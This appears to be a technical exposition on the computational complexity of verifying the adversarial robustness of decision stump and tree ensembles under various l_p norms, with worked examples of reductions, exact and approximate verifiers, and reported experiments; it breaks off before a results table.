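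Take T items with positive whole-number weights w_i and values v_i, a capacity C and a target value D, also positive whole numbers. The knapsack question asks whether some set S of items has total weight at most C and total value at least D. Wang and colleagues build an ensemble with T features and one stump for each. Stump i has its threshold at a distance of

w_i^(1/p)

above the current value of feature i. It returns D/T before the threshold and D/T − v_i after it. The attack radius is

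ε = C^(1/p).

The p-th powers of the feature changes can sum to at most ε^p = C. Crossing threshold i requires a change of w_i^(1/p), so it uses (w_i^(1/p))^p = w_i of this budget. The score starts at T × D/T = D, and crossing threshold i lowers it by v_i. Each item therefore corresponds to a possible change to one feature, with the item's weight as the budget used and its value as the drop in score.

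An attack within budget C that removes at least D from the score now exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. Given such an attack, let S be the set of features that crossed their thresholds. Any other movement used budget without changing the score, so S has total weight at most C and total value at least D, and it solves the knapsack problem. Conversely, given a set S that solves it, the attacker can move the features in S to their thresholds and leave the others alone. This stays within the budget and removes at least D from the score.

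The distance from the input to each threshold is the corresponding weight for l_1 and the square root of that weight for l_2. In general, the distance raised to the power p equals the weight, so crossing a threshold adds the same amount to the sum of p-th powers whatever p is. One construction therefore covers every p strictly between 0 and infinity.

### Closing the gaps in the printed proof

The published argument is imprecise in boundary cases. For example, the label changes only when the score falls below 0, but a set of items worth exactly D lowers it only to 0. Since the values are whole numbers, we can fix this by replacing D/T with (D − 1/2)/T in each stump, so that the score starts at D − 1/2. A set worth D or more then lowers the score to −1/2 or below, and a set worth D − 1 or less leaves it at 1/2 or above.

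The thresholds have a similar problem. In the printed construction, a stump lowers the score only when its feature exceeds the threshold, but the proof places the attacked features exactly on their thresholds. Moving a feature past its threshold uses slightly more than w_i of the budget, so a set of items that fills the capacity exactly would exceed the budget.

Under l_2, an item of weight 2 needs a threshold at distance √2, which has infinitely many digits. The translation therefore has to round the roots to write the ensemble down, and careless rounding could let in a set of items that is too heavy or exclude one that fits.

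Careful rounding solves both problems. Choose a finite decimal a_i for each threshold's distance and a finite decimal r for the radius, so that

w_i − 1/(2T) < a_i^p < w_i and C ≤ r^p < C + 1/2.

If the items in S fit into the knapsack, crossing their thresholds costs less than C, which leaves the attacker enough budget to move slightly past each threshold. Conversely, if an attacker crosses the thresholds in S within radius r, the total cost is below C + 1/2. Rounding lowered each of at most T costs by less than 1/(2T), so it lowered their total by less than 1/2. The total weight of S is therefore below C + 1, and since it is a whole number, it is at most C.

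When p is at least 1, the range allowed for a_i is at least 1/(2Tpw_i) wide, so the number of decimal places needed grows with the number of digits in T and w_i rather than with their values. A similar bound holds for any fixed p between 0 and 1. A computer can find that many digits of a root in polynomial time if p is fixed and its digits are easy to compute, so the translation remains fast.

For the knapsack problem with weights 5, 5 and 6, values 5, 5 and 7, and capacity 10, the exact l_2 thresholds are at distances √5, √5 and √6, and the radius is √10. Approximate distances of 2.2, 2.2 and 2.44 and a radius of 3.2 meet the conditions. The squared distances are 4.84, 4.84 and about 5.95, and the squared radius is 10.24. The first two items add up to 9.68 and fit, while the first and third add up to about 10.79 and don't, just as with the original weights. With a target value of 10, the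 score starts at 9.5, and the first two changes lower it to −0.5.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) proves the l_1 case using subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the positive whole numbers s_1, …, s_m add up to exactly G. In the ensemble it constructs, stump i adds s_i to the score once feature i exceeds s_i, and the label changes when the score reaches G. The attacker can change the features by at most G in total. Every feature starts at 1/(m + 1) instead of 0, so a change of s_i takes feature i past its threshold rather than just to it. These head starts add up to less than 1, so the attacker can only cross sets of thresholds whose sum is below G + 1. The label changes only if the sum is at least G, so it must be exactly G.

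In this construction, crossing a stump's threshold lowers the ensemble's score by an amount almost proportional to the perturbation budget it uses. No crossing is much more efficient than another, so the only difficulty is finding a set of crossings that uses the budget exactly.

The paper's extension to larger p incorrectly places the thresholds at s_i^p. They should be at the p-th roots of the s_i for the distances to add up correctly. For example, with the numbers 3 and 4, G = 5 and p = 2, the thresholds are at 9 and 16, and the paper sets both the radius and the required score to 25. Crossing both thresholds takes an l_2 distance of about 18 and adds 9 + 16 = 25 to the score, so an attack exists even though no selection from 3 and 4 adds up to 5. The conclusion still holds, because the rounded roots above give a valid construction for larger p.

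### Why the question is in NP

The translation shows that the check is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. To be NP-complete, the question "does an attack exist?" must also be in NP, which the printed proof doesn't address.

A certificate can list, for each feature, the interval between thresholds that the attacker moves it into. It leaves out the perturbation itself, because those numbers could have too many digits to write down. A computer adds up the levels for the listed intervals to confirm that the score is below 0. It then finds the distance from each feature's current value to its interval, and checks that the norm of these distances is within the allowed limit.

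For a whole number p, this last step uses only ordinary arithmetic, with no roots. The computer raises the distances to the p-th power, adds them up and compares the total with ε^p. Under l_2, for example, the critical radius of the three-feature ensemble is √0.5, but the computer only needs to check whether ε² is at least 0.5. If one of the chosen intervals excludes its nearer end, as "below 0.4" does in the earlier example, the total must be strictly less than ε^p, because the attacker has to go slightly past the threshold. The attack question is therefore NP-complete for l_1, l_2 and every other whole-number p.

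For p = 3/2, the terms being added involve square roots. Nobody has proved that a computer can always compare a sum of square roots with another number in polynomial time, since the two may agree to a very large number of digits. Wang and colleagues state NP-completeness for every p between 0 and infinity. NP-hardness holds for all of these p, but for fractional p this argument for membership in NP needs a further assumption, such as a fixed precision for the comparison.

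### How the costs explain the pattern

Under every norm, the attacker chooses from the same list of changes, each with a distance and a drop. The norms differ in how they convert a change's distance into a size, and in how the sizes of several changes combine. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues give the rules for combining changes to separate features. The l_infinity size of the combination is the largest of the individual sizes. The l_0 sizes add up, and so do the p-th powers of the l_p sizes.

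| Norm | Cost of changing a feature | Cost of several changes | Most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_0 | 1, whatever the distance | the sum | the K largest drops |
| l_infinity | the distance | the largest one | the largest drop within ε on every feature |
| l_p, 0 < p < infinity | the distance to the power p | the sum | a solution to a knapsack problem |

Under l_0, the attacker has a knapsack problem in which all items weigh the same, so the best choice is the most valuable items. Under l_infinity, the weights aren't added together, so the attacker can make every useful change within reach without giving up another. Under the norms in between, such as l_1 and l_2, the weights are added together and can be any positive numbers, because the thresholds can lie at any distance from the input. Every knapsack problem can therefore be written as a robustness check on some stump ensemble.

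The l_1 and l_2 checks on stumps are hard because they combine a shared budget with all-or-nothing changes that use different amounts of it. Three easy cases each lack one of these conditions. An l_0 attack on stumps has a shared budget and all-or-nothing changes, but every change uses the same amount. An l_infinity attack on stumps has all-or-nothing changes but no shared budget. An l_1 attack on a linear classifier with limited feature ranges has a shared budget, but the attacker can make part of a move for part of the gain.

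Some ensembles avoid this combination even under l_1 and l_2. If all thresholds lie at the same distance from the input, every change requires the same amount of perturbation, and the verifier can use the l_0 method. If each feature has a single threshold and all the drops are equal, the most harmful attack crosses the nearest thresholds first, so the verifier only needs to sort them by distance. The theorem concerns the whole class of stump ensembles, and a particular ensemble may be easy to check at one input and harder at another, because the distances to the thresholds depend on the input.

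The theorem applies to l_100 as well as l_2, even though l_100 is very close to l_infinity. The hard cases for large p depend on tiny differences between thresholds. For example, with p = 100, items of weight 5 and 6 have thresholds at distances of about 1.016 and 1.018, and a capacity of 10 gives a radius of about 1.023.

For most inputs, an l_infinity check would also settle whether the classifier is robust under l_100. The l_p size of a perturbation is at least its l_infinity size and at most d^(1/p) times as large, where d is the number of features. With 784 features and p = 100, this factor is about 1.07. An input that is robust under l_infinity at radius ε is also robust under l_100 at that radius, and an l_infinity attack of size ε/1.07 or less is also an l_100 attack of size at most ε. The l_infinity check is inconclusive only if the smallest l_infinity attack has a size between ε/1.07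 and ε. Under l_2 the factor is 28, so the inconclusive range is much wider, from ε/28 to ε.

### Hardness that depends on large numbers

The reduction produces hard ensembles only from hard knapsack problems, which involve large numbers. The knapsack problem's dynamic programming table also works for a stump ensemble, with a row for each feature and a column for each possible budget. If a feature has several thresholds, each entry uses the best available move, which may be to leave the feature unchanged. The l_1 and l_2 checks are therefore weakly NP-complete, meaning they are NP-complete but can be solved in pseudo-polynomial time.

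Pixel brightness, for instance, usually takes whole-number values from 0 to 255. If the attacker must also use whole numbers, every l_1 distance is a whole number, and a radius of 255, the full range of one pixel, needs only 256 columns. Under l_2, each pixel's change is squared, so the same radius needs 255² + 1 = 65,026 columns.

Small drops help in the same way. If each stump casts one vote and the majority decides, the total drop is a whole number no larger than a small multiple of T. The table can then have a column for each possible drop and store the smallest perturbation that achieves it, however many digits the thresholds have. But boosted ensembles usually have real-valued scores, and measurements such as blood pressure or sensor readings may have many decimal places. Each extra decimal place makes the budget table ten times wider under l_1 and a hundred times wider under l_2.

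## How can the l_1 and l_2 checks be carried out in practice?

Unless P = NP, no algorithm is both exact and fast on every stump ensemble under l_1 or l_2. An exact solver therefore has no useful guarantee on its running time. A verifier that lets the attacker make partial changes, or that rounds the size of each change, is always fast but fails to certify some robust inputs. If the features take only a few values, a verifier can be both exact and fast.

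### Exact answers from mixed-integer programming

Kantchelian and colleagues' program finds the smallest perturbation that changes a tree ensemble's label. It has a yes-or-no variable for each threshold and another variable for each leaf. In a stump, the threshold comparison determines the leaf, so we can drop the leaf variables.

Consider again the feature with value 0.5 and thresholds at 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Let p_1 to p_4 be 1 if the attacked value lies below the corresponding threshold and 0 otherwise. A value below one threshold is also below all the higher ones, so the program requires

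p_1 ≤ p_2 ≤ p_3 ≤ p_4.

This leaves five combinations, one for each level of the feature's step function. The feature's contribution to the score and the l_1 cost of moving it are then weighted sums of the same variables:

- contribution: −1 + 6p_4 − 4p_3 + 3p_2 − p_1
- l_1 cost: 0.4 − 0.2p_4 − 0.1p_3 − 0.1p_2 + 0.1p_1

For a value between 0.6 and 0.7, p_3 and p_4 are 1 and the others are 0, so the contribution is 1 and the cost is 0.1. Under l_2 the costs are squared distances, so the second sum becomes 0.16 − 0.12p_4 − 0.03p_3 − 0.01p_2 + 0.01p_1. The program stays linear because we square the distances before running the solver.

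The complete program minimises the total cost, subject to the ordering constraints and one constraint that forces the score to cross zero. For T stumps, it has at most T variables and at most T constraints. The program is therefore easy to write down under either norm, and the exponential time comes from solving it.

Solvers usually use branch and bound. They first let every variable take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program solvable in polynomial time. Its optimum is at least as good for the attacker as any real attack. If a variable comes out as a fraction, the solver makes two copies of the problem, with that variable set to 0 in one and to 1 in the other. It discards a copy if the optimum of that copy's linear program is no better for the attacker than the best attack found so far. In the worst case, the number of copies doubles with every stump.

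A solver that runs out of time still gives an upper limit on the critical radius, from the best attack it has found, and a lower limit, from its bound. If the lower limit exceeds ε, the input is robust, and the solver can stop without finding the smallest attack.

### A fast bound from partial changes

The linear program at the start of branch and bound can serve as a verifier by itself. For a fixed radius, it becomes the knapsack problem with divisible items, which the greedy method solves.

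At an l_1 radius of 0.9, the three-feature input is robust, because the attacker can make only one change and the largest drop is 7. The greedy method first changes the third feature, which uses 0.6 of the radius and lowers the score by 7. It then uses the remaining 0.3 to make three fifths of the change to the first feature, which lowers the score by another 3. The resulting bound on the drop is 10, which would bring the score to −1, so the method can't certify the input.

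Branch and bound would next split on the first feature. The bound is still 10 if that feature must stay unchanged and about 9.7 if it must change. Both exceed 9, so the solver has to branch again. With three features, this is no quicker than trying all eight combinations. Branching saves time when a single bound rules out a case in which many features are still undecided.

The relaxed bound is close to the true worst drop when every change has a small effect. The greedy method splits at most one change, and the whole changes it makes before that form a real attack. The bound therefore exceeds the true worst drop by less than the drop the split change would cause if made in full. In the example, the error is 3 and that full drop is 5. The bound is therefore tight for an ensemble of a thousand stumps with small scores, but it may be loose for one with a few influential stumps.

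The attacker can move a feature with several thresholds in a series of steps. For the feature above, the first 0.1 of movement gives a drop of 3, and the next 0.3 gives another 2. If a later step gives a larger drop per unit of perturbation budget than the one before it, the verifier merges the two. It can then sort all the steps together in O(T log T) time.

The verifier should first remove any single change that is larger than the radius. At a radius of 0.55, the third change is too large for the attacker to make, but the greedy method would still include eleven twelfths of it and give a bound of about 6.4. Without that change, the bound is 5.5, and the true worst drop is 5.

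### Dynamic programming with a rounded budget

Wang and colleagues adapt the knapsack table to real-valued costs by dividing the budget into steps of size ν. Let L(a, j) be a lower bound on what the first j features contribute to the score when the attacker has a budget of a steps. Their recursion is

L(a, j + 1) = min over b = 1, …, a of [L(a − b + 1, j) + C(b, j + 1)],

where C(b, j + 1) is the lowest level that feature j + 1 can reach at a cost below bν. The final answer is L(P, d), where P is the smallest whole number for which Pν exceeds the budget. If it is positive, the input is robust.

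The "+1" makes the method sound. With steps of 0.1, a move that needs a budget of 0.25 becomes available at b = 3, but the recursion deducts only b − 1 = 2 steps for it. In effect, the budget each move needs is rounded down to a whole number of steps, so the table covers every real attack that fits the total budget. The attacker can use P − 1 steps in total, which is the total budget rounded down. This second rounding is safe because each move uses a whole number of steps after the first.

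As printed, the recursion subtracts distances, which is correct for l_1. For l_2, it must start with a budget of ε² and subtract the squared distance of each move. Subtracting unsquared distances would check only the l_1 ball, which is smaller, and could certify an input that isn't robust under l_2.

The table shows how the step size affects the three-feature example at an l_1 radius of 0.9, where the true worst drop is 7.

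| Step size | Costs in steps | Budget in steps | Worst drop found | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5, 5, 6 | 9 | 7 | yes |
| 0.2 | 2, 2, 3 | 4 | 10 | no |
| 0.25 | 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 7 | yes |
| 0.3 | 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 12 | no |

A finer grid isn't always better. With two changes of 0.5, steps of 0.25 work where steps of 0.2 fail, because each change is a whole number of 0.25 steps and loses nothing to rounding.

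Rounding the costs up would be unsound. At a radius of 1.0, changing the first two features flips the label. With steps of 0.4, each change would count as two steps after rounding up. Even if the budget were also rounded up, to three steps, the table would allow only one change and wrongly certify the input.

Rounding down reduces the amount each changed feature counts toward the budget by less than ν. If the ensemble uses k features, any attack in the table therefore uses less than the budget plus kν, and the method certifies every input that would still be robust with that larger budget. To keep the excess below 1% of the budget, the table needs about 100 × k columns, however many digits the thresholds have. So the hardness theorem still allows a fast, sound verifier that fails to certify only robust inputs very close to the limit.

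### How many operations the table takes

Wang and colleagues state a running time of O(Pd + T), but following the recursion directly takes longer. Computing the entry for *a* steps means comparing *a* options, so each feature requires 1 + 2 + … + P = P(P + 1)/2 additions, and d features require on the order of P²d additions. For a 784-pixel image with a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.005, P is 61. The table has 47,824 entries, but filling it in takes about 1.5 million additions.

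Most of these additions are unnecessary because C changes only when the perturbation is large enough to reach another threshold. A feature with T_j stumps therefore has at most T_j + 1 moves worth trying, which reduces the total to the order of P(T + d). Wang and colleagues use the same shortcut in their training algorithm. The verifier can also skip features that no stump tests, which leaves at most 61 × 40 = 2,440 additions with 20 stumps.

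The stated O(Pd + T) is correct if the number of stumps per feature stays below a fixed limit, because T is then at most proportional to d. Without such a limit, the T term for this method also needs a factor of P.

### Experiments with 20 stumps

Wang and colleagues compared their l_1 table with MILP on five datasets, with one 20-stump ensemble per dataset. The verified error is the share of test inputs that the ensemble misclassifies or the verifier can't certify.

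| Dataset | l_1 radius | Step size | Verified error, MILP | Verified error, table | Seconds per input, MILP | Seconds per input, table | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 (unconfirmed) | 0.01 | 10.94% | 10.94% | 0.030 | 0.00025 | 120 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 35.06% | 35.06% | 0.017 | 0.0004 | 40 |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10.45% | 10.55% | 0.105 | 0.0013 | 81 |
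| Handwritten 1s and 5s | 0.3 | 0.005 | 3.30% | 3.35% | 0.11 | 0.0013 | 71 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 0.005 | 9.64% | 9.69% | 0.099 | 0.0012 | 82 |

The paper labels the column of radii as l_infinity, although the errors are for l_1. A later table repeats four of the errors next to explicit l_1 radii, which match the values above. For breast cancer, the later table uses an l_1 radius of 1.0 and gives a different error, so it doesn't confirm the 0.3. The paper also reports a speed-up of 71 for 1s and 5s, but its own times give about 85.

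The rounding barely changed the results. For 2s and 6s, the difference of 0.05 percentage points corresponds to one of 1,990 test images. The guarantee allows a much larger difference, since 20 features with steps of 0.005 could add up to 0.1 to the budget, a third of the radius. Few test images seem to lie close enough to the limit for this to matter.

The comparison covers only l_1 and small ensembles. It suggests using the table as a first check and MILP as a fallback for inputs the table can't certify.

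### Features with few possible values

When every feature is 0 or 1, each change adds 1 to the pth power of the l_p distance for every finite p, so the l_0 method gives the exact answer. An l_1 radius of 3 allows three changes, and an l_2 radius of 3 allows nine.

Binary features often encode a category, such as a colour, with one feature per option and exactly one set to 1. Kantchelian and colleagues enforce this with an extra constraint in their program. Switching to another option changes two features, so it uses 2 units of the budget. If the data consist only of such categories, every switch again uses the same amount, and the l_0 method works with each category as one item. If the data also include ordinary binary features, each change uses 1 or 2 units, and a budget table with at most d + 1 columns gives the exact answer.

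If the features are 8-bit numbers and the attacked input must also be stored in 8 bits, each feature's change adds a whole number to the l_1 norm or the squared l_2 norm, so the budget table is exact. The total cannot exceed 255d for the l_1 norm or 65,025d for the squared l_2 norm, so the table needs at most 255d + 1 or 65,025d + 1 columns, however large the radius. For a fixed number of bits, the running time is therefore polynomial in the numbers of features and stumps.

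An exact table is practical at the radii in these experiments. If brightness levels from 0 to 255 are scaled to the range 0 to 1, a radius of 0.3 is 76.5 levels. The exact l_1 table then has 77 columns, not many more than the approximate table's 61. An l_2 radius of 0.8 requires 41,617 columns, which is still manageable for a few dozen stumps. Exact tables become less practical with 16-bit features, where a single change can add up to 65,535 to the l_1 distance and about 4.3 billion to the squared l_2 distance.

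An attacker restricted to stored values is weaker. Suppose two pixels have the value 100, both have a threshold at 100.5, and the l_1 budget is one brightness level. An attacker who can use fractions can cross both thresholds, but an attacker limited to whole numbers can cross only one. An exact 8-bit certificate therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can alter the numbers after the program has loaded the image.

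Later work on boosted trees by Calzavara and colleagues gives another pseudo-polynomial algorithm, for the l_0 norm and every l_p norm with whole-number p. The algorithm requires different trees to have widely separated thresholds on any feature they share. Every stump ensemble meets this condition if we merge the stumps on each feature into one tree, because no two trees then share a feature. The attacker chooses at most one new leaf in each tree to maximize the total gain while keeping the combined perturbation within the budget.

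### Certificates for a smoothed ensemble

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, change the classifier instead of speeding up the check. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly, so it can't change the probability of a label by much. If the correct label has probability q above 1/2, the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every perturbation smaller than

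- 2λ(q − 1/2) in l_1, when the noise on each feature is uniform between −λ and λ;
- σΦ⁻¹(q) in l_2, when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

For most classifiers, nobody can compute q efficiently, so the verifier estimates it from random samples, typically 100,000 per input, and the resulting certificate has a small chance of being wrong. For stump ensembles, Horváth and colleagues calculate q exactly. The noise is independent across features, so each feature's step function takes each of its levels with a known probability, and these probabilities can be combined across features by dynamic programming. Its table resembles the knapsack table, except that each entry is a sum of probabilities instead of the value of the best option.

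For the three-feature example with uniform noise between −1 and 1, the first two features each cross their threshold with probability 0.25, and the third with probability 0.2. The table gives the probability of each total drop in the score:

| Features included | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first and second | 0.5625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
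| all three | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.1125 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.0125 |

The label flips when the drop exceeds 9, which happens with probability 0.1375. So q is 0.8625, and the smoothed classifier is robust to every l_1 perturbation smaller than 0.725.

With arbitrary scores, the number of columns could double with each feature. Horváth and colleagues avoid this by restricting the stumps' scores to a grid, usually of 100 steps, when they build the ensemble. An ensemble of M stumps then needs at most 100M + 1 columns. Without such a restriction, calculating q would be at least as hard as subset sum. If every threshold crossing has probability 1/2, calculating q amounts to counting the sets of changes whose total drop stays within a limit, and comparing the counts for two neighbouring limits would show whether any set adds up to a particular total. The same grid would also make the exact l_1 or l_2 check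 on the unsmoothed ensemble tractable, using the table that stores the smallest perturbation needed for each possible drop.

The experiments cover l_1 and l_2. The method also works for other norms if suitable noise exists that is independent across features and has a known formula for the radius. It can combine an l_p limit on numerical features with an l_0 limit on categorical ones by adding the largest categorical drops to the effect of the noise. One test used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The attacker could change one categorical feature and move the normalised numerical features by up to 0.5 in l_2. Certified accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 53.9%, compared with 68.1% when the categorical features stayed fixed.

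Exact calculation is faster than sampling and can certify larger radii. On handwritten 1s and 5s, it took about 0.0006 seconds per input and raised the average certified l_2 radius by 33% over sampling with 100,000 draws. Sampling can't establish that q is exactly 1, even if every sample has the correct label, so with 100,000 samples, 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, it can't certify a radius above about 1.9.

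Horváth and colleagues report much higher certified accuracy than Wang and colleagues had achieved with robustly trained stump ensembles. On handwritten 2s and 6s, it rose from 66.5% to 93.9% at an l_1 radius of 1.0, and from 23.0% to 89.6% at an l_2 radius of 0.8. The l_1 improvement comes from a different classifier, which was trained differently, uses smoothing, and has more than 500 stumps instead of 40. It can't come from a tighter verifier, because Wang and colleagues had computed their l_1 figure with exact MILP.

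The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which can behave very differently from the ensemble inside it. With strong noise on the 1s and 5s, training put some thresholds outside the range of the pixel values. A stump with such a threshold gives every unaltered image the same score and can distinguish between images only after noise is added. The smoothed classifier still reached a certified accuracy of 87.3% at an l_1 radius of 4.

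## What changes when the trees have more than one split?

Ensembles of deeper trees are hard to verify exactly under any norm, including l_0 and l_infinity. The fast methods for stumps rely on splitting the score into one function per feature. A tree that tests two features prevents this, because the effect of changing one feature depends on the value of the other.

Suppose two trees, each with two splits, give these scores:

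| Region | Tree A | Tree B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature 2 up to 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| feature 1 up to 0.3, feature 2 above 0.3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| both features above 0.3 | −3 | 4 | 1 |

An attacker who starts at the input (0, 0) with an l_infinity radius of 0.5 can reach the lowest leaf of either tree, but not both at once, because tree A's lowest leaf needs feature 1 above 0.3 and tree B's needs it at or below 0.3. The true minimum is 1, so the input is robust. Adding the two trees' separate minima gives −6, which wrongly suggests that the label can flip. With many trees, the difficulty is finding which leaves the attacker can reach together.

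### Why the norm can't make the check easy

Kantchelian and colleagues prove the hardness with 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x_0 is true, or x_1 is false, or x_2 is true", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

In the ensemble, a feature above 0.5 stands for "true". Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn. Only one path through the tree makes the clause false, which in the example is the path where x_0 is false, x_1 is true and x_2 is false. If the formula has m clauses, the leaf at the end of that path returns −m, and every other leaf returns 1. An assignment that satisfies all the clauses scores m. If any clause fails, the score is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. Some input therefore gets a positive score exactly when the formula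 has a solution.

This construction shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input at all, regardless of distance, gets the other label. To turn it into a robustness check, we only need a radius that lets the attacker reach every combination of true and false. We start with every feature at exactly 0.5, which counts as false. (If this assignment satisfies the formula, we already know the formula is satisfiable.) Under l_infinity, l_1 or l_2, any positive radius is enough, because the attacker can push any set of features slightly above 0.5. Under l_0, the radius must equal the number of features. The norm affects only the choice of radius here, whereas in the reduction for stumps it determined the knapsack's weights and capacity.

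Wang and colleagues describe this result as covering trees of depth two or more, but the clause trees have three levels of tests. A reduction from another NP-complete problem, MAX-2-SAT, covers depth two. MAX-2-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies at least k of a list of two-variable clauses. Each clause becomes a tree with two tests that returns 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Subtracting k − 1/2 from the total, spread evenly over the trees, makes the score positive exactly when at least k clauses are true. So under l_0 and l_infinity, adding a second split changes the check from nearly linear time to NP-complete.

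### Hard even with small numbers

The l_1 and l_2 checks on stumps are hard only when the numbers are large, but the clause trees contain no large numbers. Every threshold is 0.5, and no score exceeds the number of clauses in absolute value. Problems that stay NP-complete under such limits are called strongly NP-complete, and they have no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP. Storing the features in 8 bits, or even one, therefore doesn't make the checks tractable for trees as it does for stumps.

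Approximation is harder too. For stumps, the table with a rounded budget can certify every input that would still be robust with a budget 1% larger. Unless P = NP, no fast, sound verifier for all tree ensembles can guarantee to certify even the inputs that are robust at a thousand times the radius. The construction above turns an unsatisfiable formula into an input that is robust at every radius, and a satisfiable one into an input that isn't robust at any positive l_1, l_2 or l_infinity radius. A verifier with that guarantee would certify only the first kind of input, so it would solve 3-SAT.

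### Easy special cases

Verifying a tree ensemble is hard only when it has both many trees and many features. Chen and colleagues show that the exact l_infinity check on K trees with at most n leaves each and d features takes on the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d steps, whichever is smaller. If the number of trees is fixed, the verifier can try every combination of one leaf per tree. If the number of features is fixed, the thresholds divide the input space into a manageable number of boxes, which the verifier can check instead. Both approaches also work under other norms, because each combination of leaves corresponds to a box and the verifier can measure the distance to a box under any l_p.

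These limits are tight in practice. Three trees with 32 leaves each have 32,768 combinations of leaves, but twenty such trees have about 10^30.

Under l_0, a small budget also makes the check easy. Kantchelian and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the most harmful change to a single feature in O(S log S) steps, where S is the number of splits in the ensemble. The algorithm goes down each tree, recording which feature would have to change and by how much, and stops following a branch as soon as a second feature would have to change. It then combines the records from all the trees to find the feature and interval with the largest total effect.

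For any fixed l_0 budget, trying every set of features takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the budget. A 784-pixel image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. Kantchelian and colleagues instead change one feature at a time, choosing the best change at each step, until the label flips. This is a fast attack but not a sound verifier. If a tree returns "reject" only when two features are both high, raising either one alone has no effect, so the attack can miss that raising both would work.

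### Under l_infinity, compatible leaves form cliques

Chen and colleagues turn the l_infinity check into a search through a graph. Each leaf that the attacker can reach becomes a node, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair is joined. The verifier looks for cliques that contain one leaf from each tree, and the input is robust if none of them has a total score below zero.

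The method works because if every two boxes in a set overlap, all the boxes share a common point. On each feature, every box allows an interval of values. The largest lower end and the smallest upper end belong to at most two of these intervals. Those intervals overlap, so there is a value between the two ends, and it lies in every interval. Choosing such a value for each feature gives a point in all the boxes.

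The l_infinity ball is a box, with the interval from x_i − ε to x_i + ε on each feature. If every two leaves in a set overlap and each leaf meets the ball, then by the same argument, some point lies in all the leaves and in the ball. The verifier therefore only has to test boxes two at a time.

The method also works with any other box in place of the ball. The box can set a different tolerance for each sensor, or let one feature vary over its full range while the rest stay fixed. Chen and colleagues use boxes of the second kind to find pixels that can't change the label by themselves.

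### Other norms need a distance test

An l_1 or l_2 ball isn't a box, so checking that the ball and the leaves overlap in pairs doesn't show that they all share a point. For example, a ball of radius 0.7 around the origin reaches a leaf that requires x_1 ≥ 0.6 and another that requires x_2 ≥ 0.6. The two leaves overlap, but the nearest point in both is (0.6, 0.6), which is 1.2 from the origin in l_1 and about 0.85 in l_2, so it is outside the ball under either norm.

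| Norm | Distance to each leaf | Distance to the corner | Radius at which testing pairs fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |
| l_2 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.8, for example |
| l_1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1, for example |
| l_0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At an l_1 radius of 1, the attacker can reach either leaf but not both. Under l_infinity, reaching the second leaf costs nothing extra.

Testing larger groups doesn't solve the problem. With ten features and ten leaves that each require a different feature to reach 0.11, any nine leaves share a point at an l_1 distance of 0.99, which is inside the ball, but the nearest point shared by all ten is at a distance of 1.1, which is outside it.

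Wang and colleagues instead add a test for each complete clique. They intersect the clique's boxes, which gives another box, and compute its distance from the input with the nearest-point formula for a single tree. If the distance exceeds ε, they discard the clique. The test takes on the order of d steps and works for every p, including 0. The main text describes the test correctly, but the routine in the appendix has its return values swapped, so it would discard the cliques within ε of the input and keep the others.

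### Bounding the score level by level

Enumerating every clique takes exponential time, so Chen and colleagues stop early and settle for a bound. Their multi-level method works as follows:

1. Divide the trees into small groups, for example of two or three.
2. List the cliques within each group. Replace each clique by a single new leaf, whose box is the intersection of the old boxes and whose score is their sum.
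3. Treat each group as one tree, and combine the groups in the same way at the next level.
4. At any level, take the lowest score in each group and add these scores up.

The sum can't exceed the true minimum, so the input is robust if the sum is positive. The sum can include incompatible leaves from different groups, which is how the two trees at the start of this section gave −6. Merging those trees into one group gives the exact answer, 1. In general, each new level makes the bound tighter or leaves it unchanged, and the last level, where all the trees form one group, is exact. Chen and colleagues also describe a slightly tighter sum that accounts for the overlaps between each group and the next.

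Under l_1 and l_2 there is another source of error, because each group gets the whole budget to itself. The three-feature example, with its score of 9, is robust at an l_1 radius of 0.9, but the multi-level method needs all three stumps in one group to prove it:

| Groups | Largest drop allowed | Bound on the score |
|---|---|---|
| each stump alone | 5 + 5 + 7 = 17 | −8 |
| first and second together, third alone | 5 + 7 = 12 | −3 |
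| all three together | 7 | 2 |

Under l_infinity with the same radius, the first row would already be exact, because the attacker really can cross all three thresholds.

Sharing the budget between groups with the knapsack table can fail because trees can use the same feature. Suppose two trees both give a lower score once feature 1 passes 0.6. One move of 0.6 affects both trees, but a table that deducted 0.6 for each would deduct 1.2 in total. It would miss the attack at an l_1 radius of 1 and wrongly certify the input. The knapsack algorithm of Calzavara and colleagues avoids this error because it accepts only large-spread ensembles, whose trees have widely separated thresholds.

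### How tight and how fast the bound is

Chen and colleagues tested the l_infinity method on boosted trees for nine datasets, using MILP to find the exact critical radius. They also tried the linear program from the first step of branch and bound. These are four of the results for ordinarily trained ensembles:

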